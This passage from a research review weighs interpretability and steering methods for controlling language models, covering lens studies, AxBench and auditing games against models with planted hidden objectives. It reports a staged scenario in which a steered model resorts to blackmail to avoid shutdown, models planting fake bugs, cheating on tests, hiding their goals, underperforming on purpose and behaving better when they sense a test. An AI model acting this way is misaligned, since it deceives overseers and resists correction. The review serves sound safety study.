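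The study also provides evidence about the pathway, which most steering studies lack. The researchers identified the 1 per cent of attention heads in the relevant layers that most strongly copy lens directions from one position to another. They then told the model that somebody might have inserted a thought into its activations, inserted one, and asked it to name the thought. Switching off the copying heads lowered the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off random heads in the same layers did not lower it. Switching off the copying heads also changed ordinary next-word predictions at 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

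### Which abilities survive suppression

To see what a model can do without the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token position across a band of layers. They spared the words the unedited model was most likely to output next, so that the edit would not simply block the answer. They tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks, varying how many layers the edit covered, and compared its scores with those of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

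| Almost unaffected, even by heavy suppression | Well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Questions with an intermediate step |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Open trivia questions |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Summarising |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English | Translating |
| Picking the odd one out | Analogies, simple ciphers and sonnets |

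Accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell to nearly zero. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results internally.

The researchers describe the abilities that survive as "automatic" and those that suffer as flexible, but the two are hard to separate. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not need the J-space. That fits the results on multiple-choice questions but not on trivia questions, which also test facts and which the suppressed model answered badly. The effect of suppression seems to depend on the form of the answer as well as the knowledge required.

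The same edit can also change one use of a piece of information without changing another. After a swap from "Spanish" to "French", Sonnet 4.5 identified a Spanish passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, a swap changed the model's report of a line's length from 46 characters to 65 but did not change where the model broke the line.

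This selectivity has drawbacks for an operator. Someone who intervened to make the model write in French would change what it said about the language but not how it wrote. Trying to change only the capital of France would also change the language and the continent. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space.

The choice of layer can reverse an intervention's effect. The researchers wrote 63 prompts that implied a concept without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. Suppressing "France" in later layers made the model less likely to name the country. Suppressing it in earlier layers hardly affected naming, but it made the model wrongly answer "France" about five times as often when asked for any country except the one described. The model apparently needs the early representation to avoid the word.

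The swaps reach level 2 on the scale of evidence for control because they worked better than other edits of equal size. They meet part of level 3 because the researchers named the expected answer before each swap and could estimate its chance of success. But three in ten swaps failed on the best models, and the right strength depended on the subject. Suppression also had side effects that varied between models. In Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, a milder version made the model's descriptions of its own experience and an imagined person's flat and mechanical. In Haiku 4.5, it made the text incoherent before any such change appeared.

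### Counterfactual reflection training

The account of the J-space led to a prediction about training. If a model reasons with directions for words it could say, then teaching it what to say if somebody interrupts should change what it does when nobody interrupts. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5:

1. They ran the model on 10,000 tasks and cut each run off at a random turn.
2. At that point they added a question asking the model to reflect, such as what the most honest course of action would be.
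3. The model wrote a reflection with the help of twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.
4. The researchers deleted the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone.

The training never rewarded or demonstrated better behaviour on the test tasks, and the tests never asked for a reflection. One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted a fake one, and the model had to report on progress. In the other, the model played 100 professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive, such as a legal assistant told to exaggerate risks so that clients would pay more. A language model scored the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest).

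After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" ranked higher in the lens before the model had written anything. The researchers then removed the directions for the ethics-related words that had risen most, 176 for the first test and 63 for the second.

| Test | Original model | Trained model | Original, directions removed | Trained, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
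| Deceptive roles | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the directions eliminated almost all of the improvement and left the original model's score unchanged, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. The second result is weaker than the trained model's rise from 0.05 to 0.23 suggests, because the original model's score rose too. The gap between them narrowed only from 0.33 to 0.25, so by this comparison the removed directions account for about a quarter of the improvement.

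The researchers had also chosen the words by looking at the lens output on the test prompts. A stricter check would choose the words on one set of prompts, remove them on another, and compare the result with removing an equal number of unrelated directions that had also risen.

This method changes behaviour through fine-tuning. The researchers used the explanation to devise the training and to test why it worked. It is unclear whether the explanation also gives better control, because they compared the trained model with the original and not with one trained directly on honest answers.

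### Limits and outside checks

The lens has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write. For example, it shows "blackmail" as "black", so a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues tried an extension that averages the activations just before a word would appear in specially written passages. They used it to replace "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven", which changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. But the extension sometimes showed the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

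A list of words also does not show how the words relate, and some lists make no sense to the researchers. When they built an attribution graph from lens directions, most of the influence on the output ran through the unlabelled remainder, so coverage is low, even though the labelled part mattered a great deal for the behaviours they tested. They do not claim that monitoring the J-space would catch every harmful plan, since a model might carry out a well-practised one without using the J-space. The lens showed words such as "fraud" in models deliberately trained to misbehave, and suppressing words such as "fictional" made one model less likely to remark that it was being tested.

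Earlier work supports part of the account. Gurnee and colleagues report that Li and colleagues used the logit lens to read the intermediate step of a multi-step question from a model's middle layers, and changed the answer by editing along the same directions. Others found English-like intermediate steps in models working in other languages.

The success rates above all come from Anthropic's own models, which outsiders cannot edit. Other researchers can repeat the experiments on open models, using code that Anthropic has released and a demonstration it built with Neuronpedia. Replication on smaller models would be especially useful, because the researchers do not know how the J-space changes with model size, and Haiku 4.5 already had a lower success rate than the larger models.

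### Directions for emotions

In April, before the workspace paper, Anthropic published a study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had the model write short stories in which characters felt each one. They fed the stories back into the model, recorded its activations, and extracted the pattern characteristic of each emotion. They checked these patterns on a large and varied collection of documents.

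Stories about fear and stories about pride differ not only in emotion but also in their events and the words their characters use. *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, a 2026 conference paper, partly controls for these differences by using input texts without any emotion words and guiding the model to express different emotions about them. Differences in the activations therefore could not come from emotional words in the input.

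Anthropic concluded that the model's representations of the assistant's emotional reactions affect its behaviour, whether or not they resemble human feelings. Luo Lab at Stanford University wrote in a commentary that the experiments suggest "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" could be useful for language models.

It is less certain how precise such an intervention could be. Gurnee and colleagues report that the emotions study found the same directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. Strengthening "desperation" to change how the assistant acts might therefore also change how the model interprets a desperate user. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure both effects after the same edit.

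### Two features for "green"

In May, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of early results, included a study by Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner of why features with similar labels can have different effects. They asked a model for the colour of grass in one word. Two features from a cross-layer transcoder were active on the same token, in similar middle layers. Both responded to texts about green, mostly computer code, and both directly promoted words for green. Suppressing feature A changed nothing, but suppressing feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red".

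The researchers then looked at which later features each one influences. They ranked the connections by weight, adjusted for how often the connected features are active together, so that the ranking would reflect connections that matter on real text. Feature A mainly influenced features for hexadecimal colour codes, which web pages use to specify colours. Feature B influenced features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model say "green".

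This suggested a new test. If feature A represents green as a hex code, suppressing it should change the model's answer when someone asks for that code. Doing so changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

To see whether connections help in general, Goel and colleagues assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the answer to a particular prompt. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 different kinds of information and had it rank the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature. The score was

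normalised rank = (rank given to the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A score of 0 means that the right feature came first every time, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
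| All three | 0.355 |

Given only the activating texts, which are the usual basis for labels, the model did little better than chance. Adding the promoted words hardly helped. Adding the connections helped more, but the gain was still small. Random ordering would put the right feature at position 2.5 out of four on average, and a score of 0.355 corresponds to about position 2.1. With only ten groups, a few lucky or unlucky cases could shift these averages considerably. The researchers ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

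They also applied the method to a staged scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku 4.5 generally refuses to use the affair as blackmail. Of several features related to desperation, only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model resort to blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. This result fits the explanation well, but it covers only one feature in one scenario, so it is level 1 evidence of control.

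### Forecasting an effect or searching for one

Researchers could have found feature B without looking at any connections by suppressing each feature separately and seeing which one changed the model's answer. They had to run tests like this anyway to identify the right candidate in each of the ten groups. Such a search is quick with three to five candidates and one prompt, and it is far more reliable than a ranking that scores 0.355.

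But a search finds only what works on the prompts somebody tries. Anyone who searched with the question about grass would have dismissed feature A as inactive, and might then have been surprised when suppressing it corrupted a colour code on a web page. The connections pointed to a situation where the feature matters. Knowing about such situations is more valuable for safety, because nobody can test every input a deployed model will receive.

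The word swaps let a researcher predict more than the feature rankings do. Before replacing "spider" with "ant", a researcher can predict the new answer, "6", and can check how strongly "spider" is present to judge whether the swap is likely to work. The ranking experiment tested only predictions of which feature would have an effect, not what the new answer would be or how strong an edit it would take. With a transcoder as large as the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, testing every feature on every prompt is impractical, and a ranking this close to chance would shorten the search only slightly.

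## Benchmarks: does understanding give better control than simpler methods?

Gurnee and colleagues compared their word swaps with other edits to Claude's activations. These comparisons show which directions matter inside a model. To show that understanding also improves control, researchers need edits that work better than prompting and fine-tuning on the same task.

Comparing an intervention with a random change of the same size to the activations shows how much of its effect comes from merely disturbing the model. Comparing learned features with a simple probe on the original activations shows whether the features add anything to what labelled examples provide. A prompting baseline shows whether control requires access to the model's internals, and a fine-tuning baseline shows whether editing activations works better than ordinary training.

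The competing methods also need the same information. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend matching the supervision, because a method that learns from labelled examples has an advantage over one that does not. The effort put into the baselines matters too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a team that wanted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to win and had several promising early results. Each time they tried hard to find a strong baseline, the improvement disappeared.

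### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts taken from the published labels of SAE features for Gemma 2, a family of open Google models. It tested the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions at two layers each. The methods could learn from 144 examples per concept. GPT-4o mini wrote half of them to express the concept, and the other half were ordinary answers from Gemma.

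In the steering test, Gemma had to answer everyday instructions while working the concept into its answers. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. An answer that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignores the instruction gets 0, however strongly it expresses the concept. For methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

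A separate test measured how well each method detected a concept in a text. The table gives averages over both models and all the layers tested.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, with an instruction written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning a small edit to the activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
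| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained both to detect and to steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

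Prompting scored highest overall, but still less than half the maximum. Its lead was largest on the bigger model, where it scored about 1.07 and the best fine-tuning method scored about 0.77. SAE features did worse than the simpler method of subtracting one set of average activations from another.

The detection scores are less impressive than they look. Counting words, without using Gemma, gave an AUROC of 0.914, so a method could score well by relying on telltale words.

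The SAEs' poor result may come partly from their labels, which automatic tools wrote. Wu and colleagues concede that such labels often describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that the concepts are often very fine-grained and that the instructions were not designed to test particular concepts. However, the concepts came from the SAEs' own list, so each one supposedly had a matching feature, which should have helped the SAEs.

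### Attempts to overtake prompting

According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), choosing features by their influence on the model's output improves SAE steering enough to close most of the gap with the supervised methods.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts. They looked for features active on posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches from each site. On several sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

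That comparison favors the SAE features because the LoRA score came from the original 500 concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen's method selects common topics that match a feature well. Prompting also scored higher on the new topics than on the old ones, and LoRA might have too. Prompting still scored higher than the SAE features. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for production.

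Other methods have overtaken prompting on AxBench's own score. The most successful of those tested by Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, came from studying what a prompt does to a model's activations. They ran models on the same response with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. So they trained an edit whose strength varies from token to token:

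h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction and α sets the overall strength. The middle term sets how much to steer each token, based on that token's own activations. Heyman and Vandeputte applied the edit at every layer and trained it to reproduce the activations the prompt had produced. This version, A-PSR, scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model, against 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on the larger one, against 1.075. The gains came from expressing the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model the answers also became noticeably less relevant.

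This is some of the best evidence from these benchmarks that studying a model's internals can improve control. A constant-strength version trained the same way scored 0.783 and 1.053 on the two models, so varying the strength by token helped on both. When Heyman and Vandeputte instead trained the edits to make the desired response more likely, varying the strength helped on the larger model but lowered the smaller model's score from 0.792 to 0.690. The discovery about tokens was therefore useful, but not reliably. The method also needs a prompt that already works, because it learns by imitation.

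Combining prompting and steering can also work better than using either alone. In a test of formatting instructions on the larger Gemma model, prompting alone succeeded in 85.7 per cent of cases and the best steering method alone in 71.9 per cent. The best combination succeeded in 93.1 per cent.

AxBench measures few side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and combined eleven measures of damage, including losses in knowledge, mathematics and safety. No activation steering method expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage. The table shows some results for the smaller model. Score changes are relative to the unsteered model, on scales from 0 to 2. The last column gives the average share of the overall improvement that remained in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

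| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Retained in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Prompting is clearly better than the last two methods in the table, which have weaker effects and do more damage. Someone who needs a concept expressed more strongly than a prompt can manage might choose A-PSR and accept less relevant answers. A-PSR also lets them adjust the strength in small steps. The choice also depends on how much weight each kind of damage gets, and Yang and colleagues weighted all eleven kinds equally.

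The result depends on the behaviour too. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), prompting was still the strongest method on AxBench, but a new steering method beat it on tests of truthfulness, personality traits and emotion in all three models. A topic is easy to name in an instruction, but it may be harder to describe exactly how truthful or extraverted an answer should be.

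Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow instructions. This doesn't matter to a developer who wants control, since the training has already happened. A better objection is that the AxBench score does not measure what happens when a user tries to override the instruction. Prompts are vulnerable to this, so a weaker method might still be worth using if users could not override it with their own instructions.

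### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in users' requests, even when the user has added a jailbreak. The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because they thought a classifier that used only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

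The classifiers were trained on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model's activations for 4,046 prompts. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as those that quoted a dangerous request but asked the model only to repeat it in capital letters.

- A linear probe on the full activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks.
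- A classifier with a single SAE feature could not even fit the training data.
- A classifier with about 20 features did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on the new ones.
- A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did significantly worse on the new prompts than one on the originals, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

The researchers suspected that the SAE's training data had included too few conversations, so they trained it further on chat data. This closed only about half the gap.

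The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. In that case, the SAE could be working properly while the probe combines many concepts. Or the model may have a single concept that the SAE failed to learn. Good reconstruction does not rule this out. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance.

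The SAE did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in accidental formatting details, such as ending in brackets. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before the comparison, and they acknowledge that this may have helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the wrong pattern. But according to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, simple methods without SAEs find such flaws about as well. The same paper found that adding SAEs to a collection of ordinary classifiers did not consistently improve its performance.

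The DeepMind test was about detection, so it bears only indirectly on control. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a more direct comparison from the CLaS-Bench benchmark, in which researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Steering with a difference between average activations scored 84.5, while steering with the same calculation on SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods acted at different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

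### The move to pragmatic interpretability

Smith and colleagues write that their result alone would not have made them change direction, but other groups had found that SAEs also did poorly at steering and at removing knowledge from models. The DeepMind team argued that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat the baselines. The team gave SAE research lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among others.

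In December 2025 the team extended this reasoning to its whole programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The essay recommends first choosing a "proxy task", a measurable task on which success would be real evidence of progress towards a safety goal. It then recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or steering, and designing new ones only when those fail.

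The team argues mainly from its own experience. For much of 2024 it judged SAEs by how accurately they reproduced activations with a given number of features. Those scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. The researchers say they learned far more from practical tests like the one on harmful requests.

Their leading example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of existing tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They got this useful result without a near-complete explanation of the model.

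The DeepMind team accepts that this is broader than mechanistic interpretability. It does not say that others should stop trying to fully reverse-engineer models, and it cannot rule out that they will succeed.

One critic, commenting under the essay, argued that planning research around its expected usefulness steers people away from important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects instead that researchers who adopt the pragmatic approach still have to do the extra work of interpretability while competing with methods that avoid it. It argues that the work that survives is then whatever scores well, whether or not it produced any understanding.

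The critics are right that a benchmark can reward only what it measures, and a theory may become useful long after somebody works it out. This is a reason to continue the research, but it is not evidence that a fuller explanation gives better control today. DeepMind's tests, in turn, are evidence against only one tool, SAEs, which performed poorly on several tasks. The tests do not cover the neuron circuits and word directions that researchers developed later, so they provide little evidence about how useful an accurate explanation of a mechanism would be.

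### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers can also compare interpretability methods by how accurately they find a mechanism. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a two-part benchmark for this, with four tasks and five models.

In the first, each method looks for the circuit that performs a task. A researcher submits circuits of several sizes, or a ranking of components from which to build them. The score is the area under a curve that plots faithfulness against circuit size, so a method scores well if even its small circuits are faithful. The best results came from methods based on attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component without a separate experiment for each, and mask optimisation, which learns which components to keep.

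The second part tests whether a method can find an intermediate variable, such as the state in the prompt about Dallas. The researcher submits a location in the network and a way of converting the activations there into separate variables. The benchmark then changes the chosen variable and checks whether the model's output changes as expected. Distributed alignment search, a supervised method, did best. SAE features did no better than the model's own neurons.

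*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on this benchmark. Entrants improved circuit discovery by combining several methods and dropping components whose importance was unstable. In locating intermediate variables, methods that used nonlinear functions did substantially better than earlier methods.

Progress on circuits is easier to interpret than progress on variables. For variables, a better score may be weaker evidence about the network if it comes from a more flexible map, given Sutter and colleagues' proof about nonlinear maps.

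Mueller and colleagues conclude that the field has made real progress, and their benchmark shows that some methods find the causally relevant components of a model better than others. But it does not compare the resulting interventions with prompting or fine-tuning, so a method could rank first in both parts of the benchmark and still give a developer less control than a well-written instruction.

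### Locating, detecting and controlling

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that tracing where a model stores a fact barely helps predict how well an edit at a given layer will work. AxBench shows a similar gap for concepts, with the linear probe among the best methods for detecting them but among the worst for steering. Using labelled examples to choose SAE features raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score.

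Makelov and colleagues' three-value network shows how this can happen. A probe could read the input perfectly from the value that is not connected to the output, but changing that value would have no effect. Training a probe does not favor values that affect the output.

Researchers therefore get better results when they choose features by their effect on the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* reports that the inputs that activate a feature poorly predict how well it steers. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several tasks and steering methods, that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour were not the best set for steering it.

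In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which features will work for steering from an SAE's weights alone, by measuring how close each feature's direction lies to others. The strongest rank correlation between this measure and the amount of steering needed had an absolute value of 0.546, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. In Qwen3-8B, the measure predicted whether a feature would respond at all, but not how much steering a responsive feature needed. The measure could shorten a search for useful features but not replace it.

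Galeone and colleagues used geometry to study the gap between detection and control in their example of a model that invents facts about nonexistent places. They built two directions from the vectors the model uses to produce words. The detection direction was the average vector for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" minus the average for confident ones such as "The". The refusal direction contrasted words such as "No" and "cannot" with words such as "Yes".

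The detection direction separated real from invented names almost perfectly in Gemma 2 2B. Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. In four models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, the cosine ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. Two unrelated directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream would typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02.

This small positive cosine may come largely from Galeone and colleagues' choice of words, though they treat it as a stable property of language models. "I" is on the favoured side of both lists, "The" is on the opposed side of both, and "It" is on the favoured side of one and the opposed side of the other. If all the word vectors were equally long and at right angles to one another, these overlaps alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The finding that the two directions are far from identical holds either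 way.

The paper's statement that the detection direction "barely steers behavior" is also too strong. Adding the direction built from words reduced invented answers from about 70 to 40 per cent, and the model did not wrongly refuse any of the 50 questions about real things. However, a second detection direction, computed from activations, made the model invent more.

Galeone and colleagues then rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal:

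v = cos 15° · d + sin 15° · r ≈ 0.97 d + 0.26 r

Here d is the detection direction and r is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to it. The rotation raises the cosine with the refusal direction from 0.12 to about 0.37. On 30 questions about plausible-sounding invented things, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", steering along v raised correct refusals from 13 to 60 per cent. On 30 questions with obviously invented names, it raised them from 40 to 73 per cent. The model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things.

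These gains show that steering works, but not that rotating the direction helps. The figures of 13 and 40 per cent are for the model without steering, and Galeone and colleagues did not try the unrotated direction on these questions. In an earlier test with 20 invented names, the model refused 60 per cent of the questions without steering, 85 per cent with the unrotated direction and 90 per cent with the rotated one, a difference of one question between the two directions.

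The results also varied between models. The rotated direction needed a strength of 15 in Gemma 2 2B and 5 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Llama 3.2 1B already refused every invented name, although its two directions were also nearly at right angles. Gemma 2 9B had much the same geometry as Gemma 2 2B but resisted steering. Galeone and colleagues therefore conclude that the angle cannot predict whether a behaviour is steerable. Only one model had more than 2 billion parameters, and it resisted steering, so the study offers little basis for expecting the method to work on production models.

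### Where nobody has labelled examples

Supporters of SAEs can reply that most of these tests begin with a known concept and labelled examples of it, and that an SAE needs neither.

This advantage matters less now that labels are cheap. Each example for AxBench cost less than $0.00006, so the 144 examples for a concept cost less than one cent. Anyone who can describe a concept can have a language model write examples of it, then use them to train a probe or a steering direction. SAEs are most useful before anyone has described the concept. After that, other methods usually give better control, and even Jørgensen and Hansen needed labelled posts to find the features that steered well. Wu and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. For example, researchers could use an SAE to find a concept and a supervised method to control it.

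Smith and colleagues still expect SAEs to help with unexplained failures, where researchers don't know what they are looking for. Their discovery of the formatting differences is a small example of SAEs being useful for exploration. It doesn't show that SAEs are necessary, because simpler methods can find similar flaws.

The reply is most persuasive for behaviours that lack reliable examples. A language model can write thousands of stories about lying, but a direction learned from them might detect stories about lying and miss a model that is deceiving its user. Labelled examples of the real behaviour may not exist, and without them researchers also cannot easily check whether an SAE feature has the right label. To compare the methods fairly, researchers have to give a model a hidden behaviour and test whether investigators who do not know what it is can find it.

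## Blind tests in which the answer was planted

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and another team tries to find out what it is. The first team knows the answer, so it can check the second team's report. This isn't possible with an ordinary model, because nobody has a list of its real goals.

### The first game

The best-known of these tests comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. Their model secretly aimed for high scores from its reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) studies a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same goal and describes how researchers planted it. They first trained the model on documents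 about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, such as marking down advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

To win, investigators had to find the goal behind the model's odd habits. Three of the four teams did. They could examine the model's weights and training data, and they used SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only exchange text with the model, and it failed. Because that team lacked the training data as well as the weights, the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

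In a later experiment, Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the model's own training data, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. The SAE may have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents. Such a search would be little help in a real audit if the harmful data were extremely rare or no specific data were responsible, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out.

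### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A test on one model is a narrow basis for general conclusions, and human teams cannot repeat it once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models by training them on documents that described it, and in others with conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained the models not to confess, with either a milder or a stricter version of this training.

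Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the investigator. It could always chat with the model being tested, and in most tests it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if a language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each tool.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best three tools were all black-box, meaning that they used only the model's text:

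| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model continues plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The model has to continue from chosen opening words | 51.6% |

In all three cases, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same methods did no better than chat.

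The five white-box tools, which read or change activations, were two kinds of steering, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change from white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | +0.9 points |
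| Documents | Stricter | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stricter | −3.8 points |

Each row covers 14 models, so the average change over all 56 was close to zero. One tool, steering the models towards honesty, lowered that average. It cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator followed the false leads. The other four white-box tools must have averaged about 39 per cent, slightly better than chat and well below the best black-box tools.

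Some tools helped a lot with particular models. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In the version with documents and milder training, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAEs, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with each of two black-box tools. No white-box tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. But when the model was made to write users' messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to the answer.

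These scores also depend on the investigator. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the same evidence.

Black-box methods also work better when a model mentions its planted behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of 163 models with planted biases, in which black-box success correlated at 0.79 with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. White-box tools should matter most for models that don't mention their planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one such case, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.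 But on their own hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stricter training, no tool of either kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

### Activation oracles

A list of SAE features still needs interpretation, which may be one reason the investigator made poor use of it. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The researcher writes a question with placeholder tokens in front of it. After the second layer, the method adds an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

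h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

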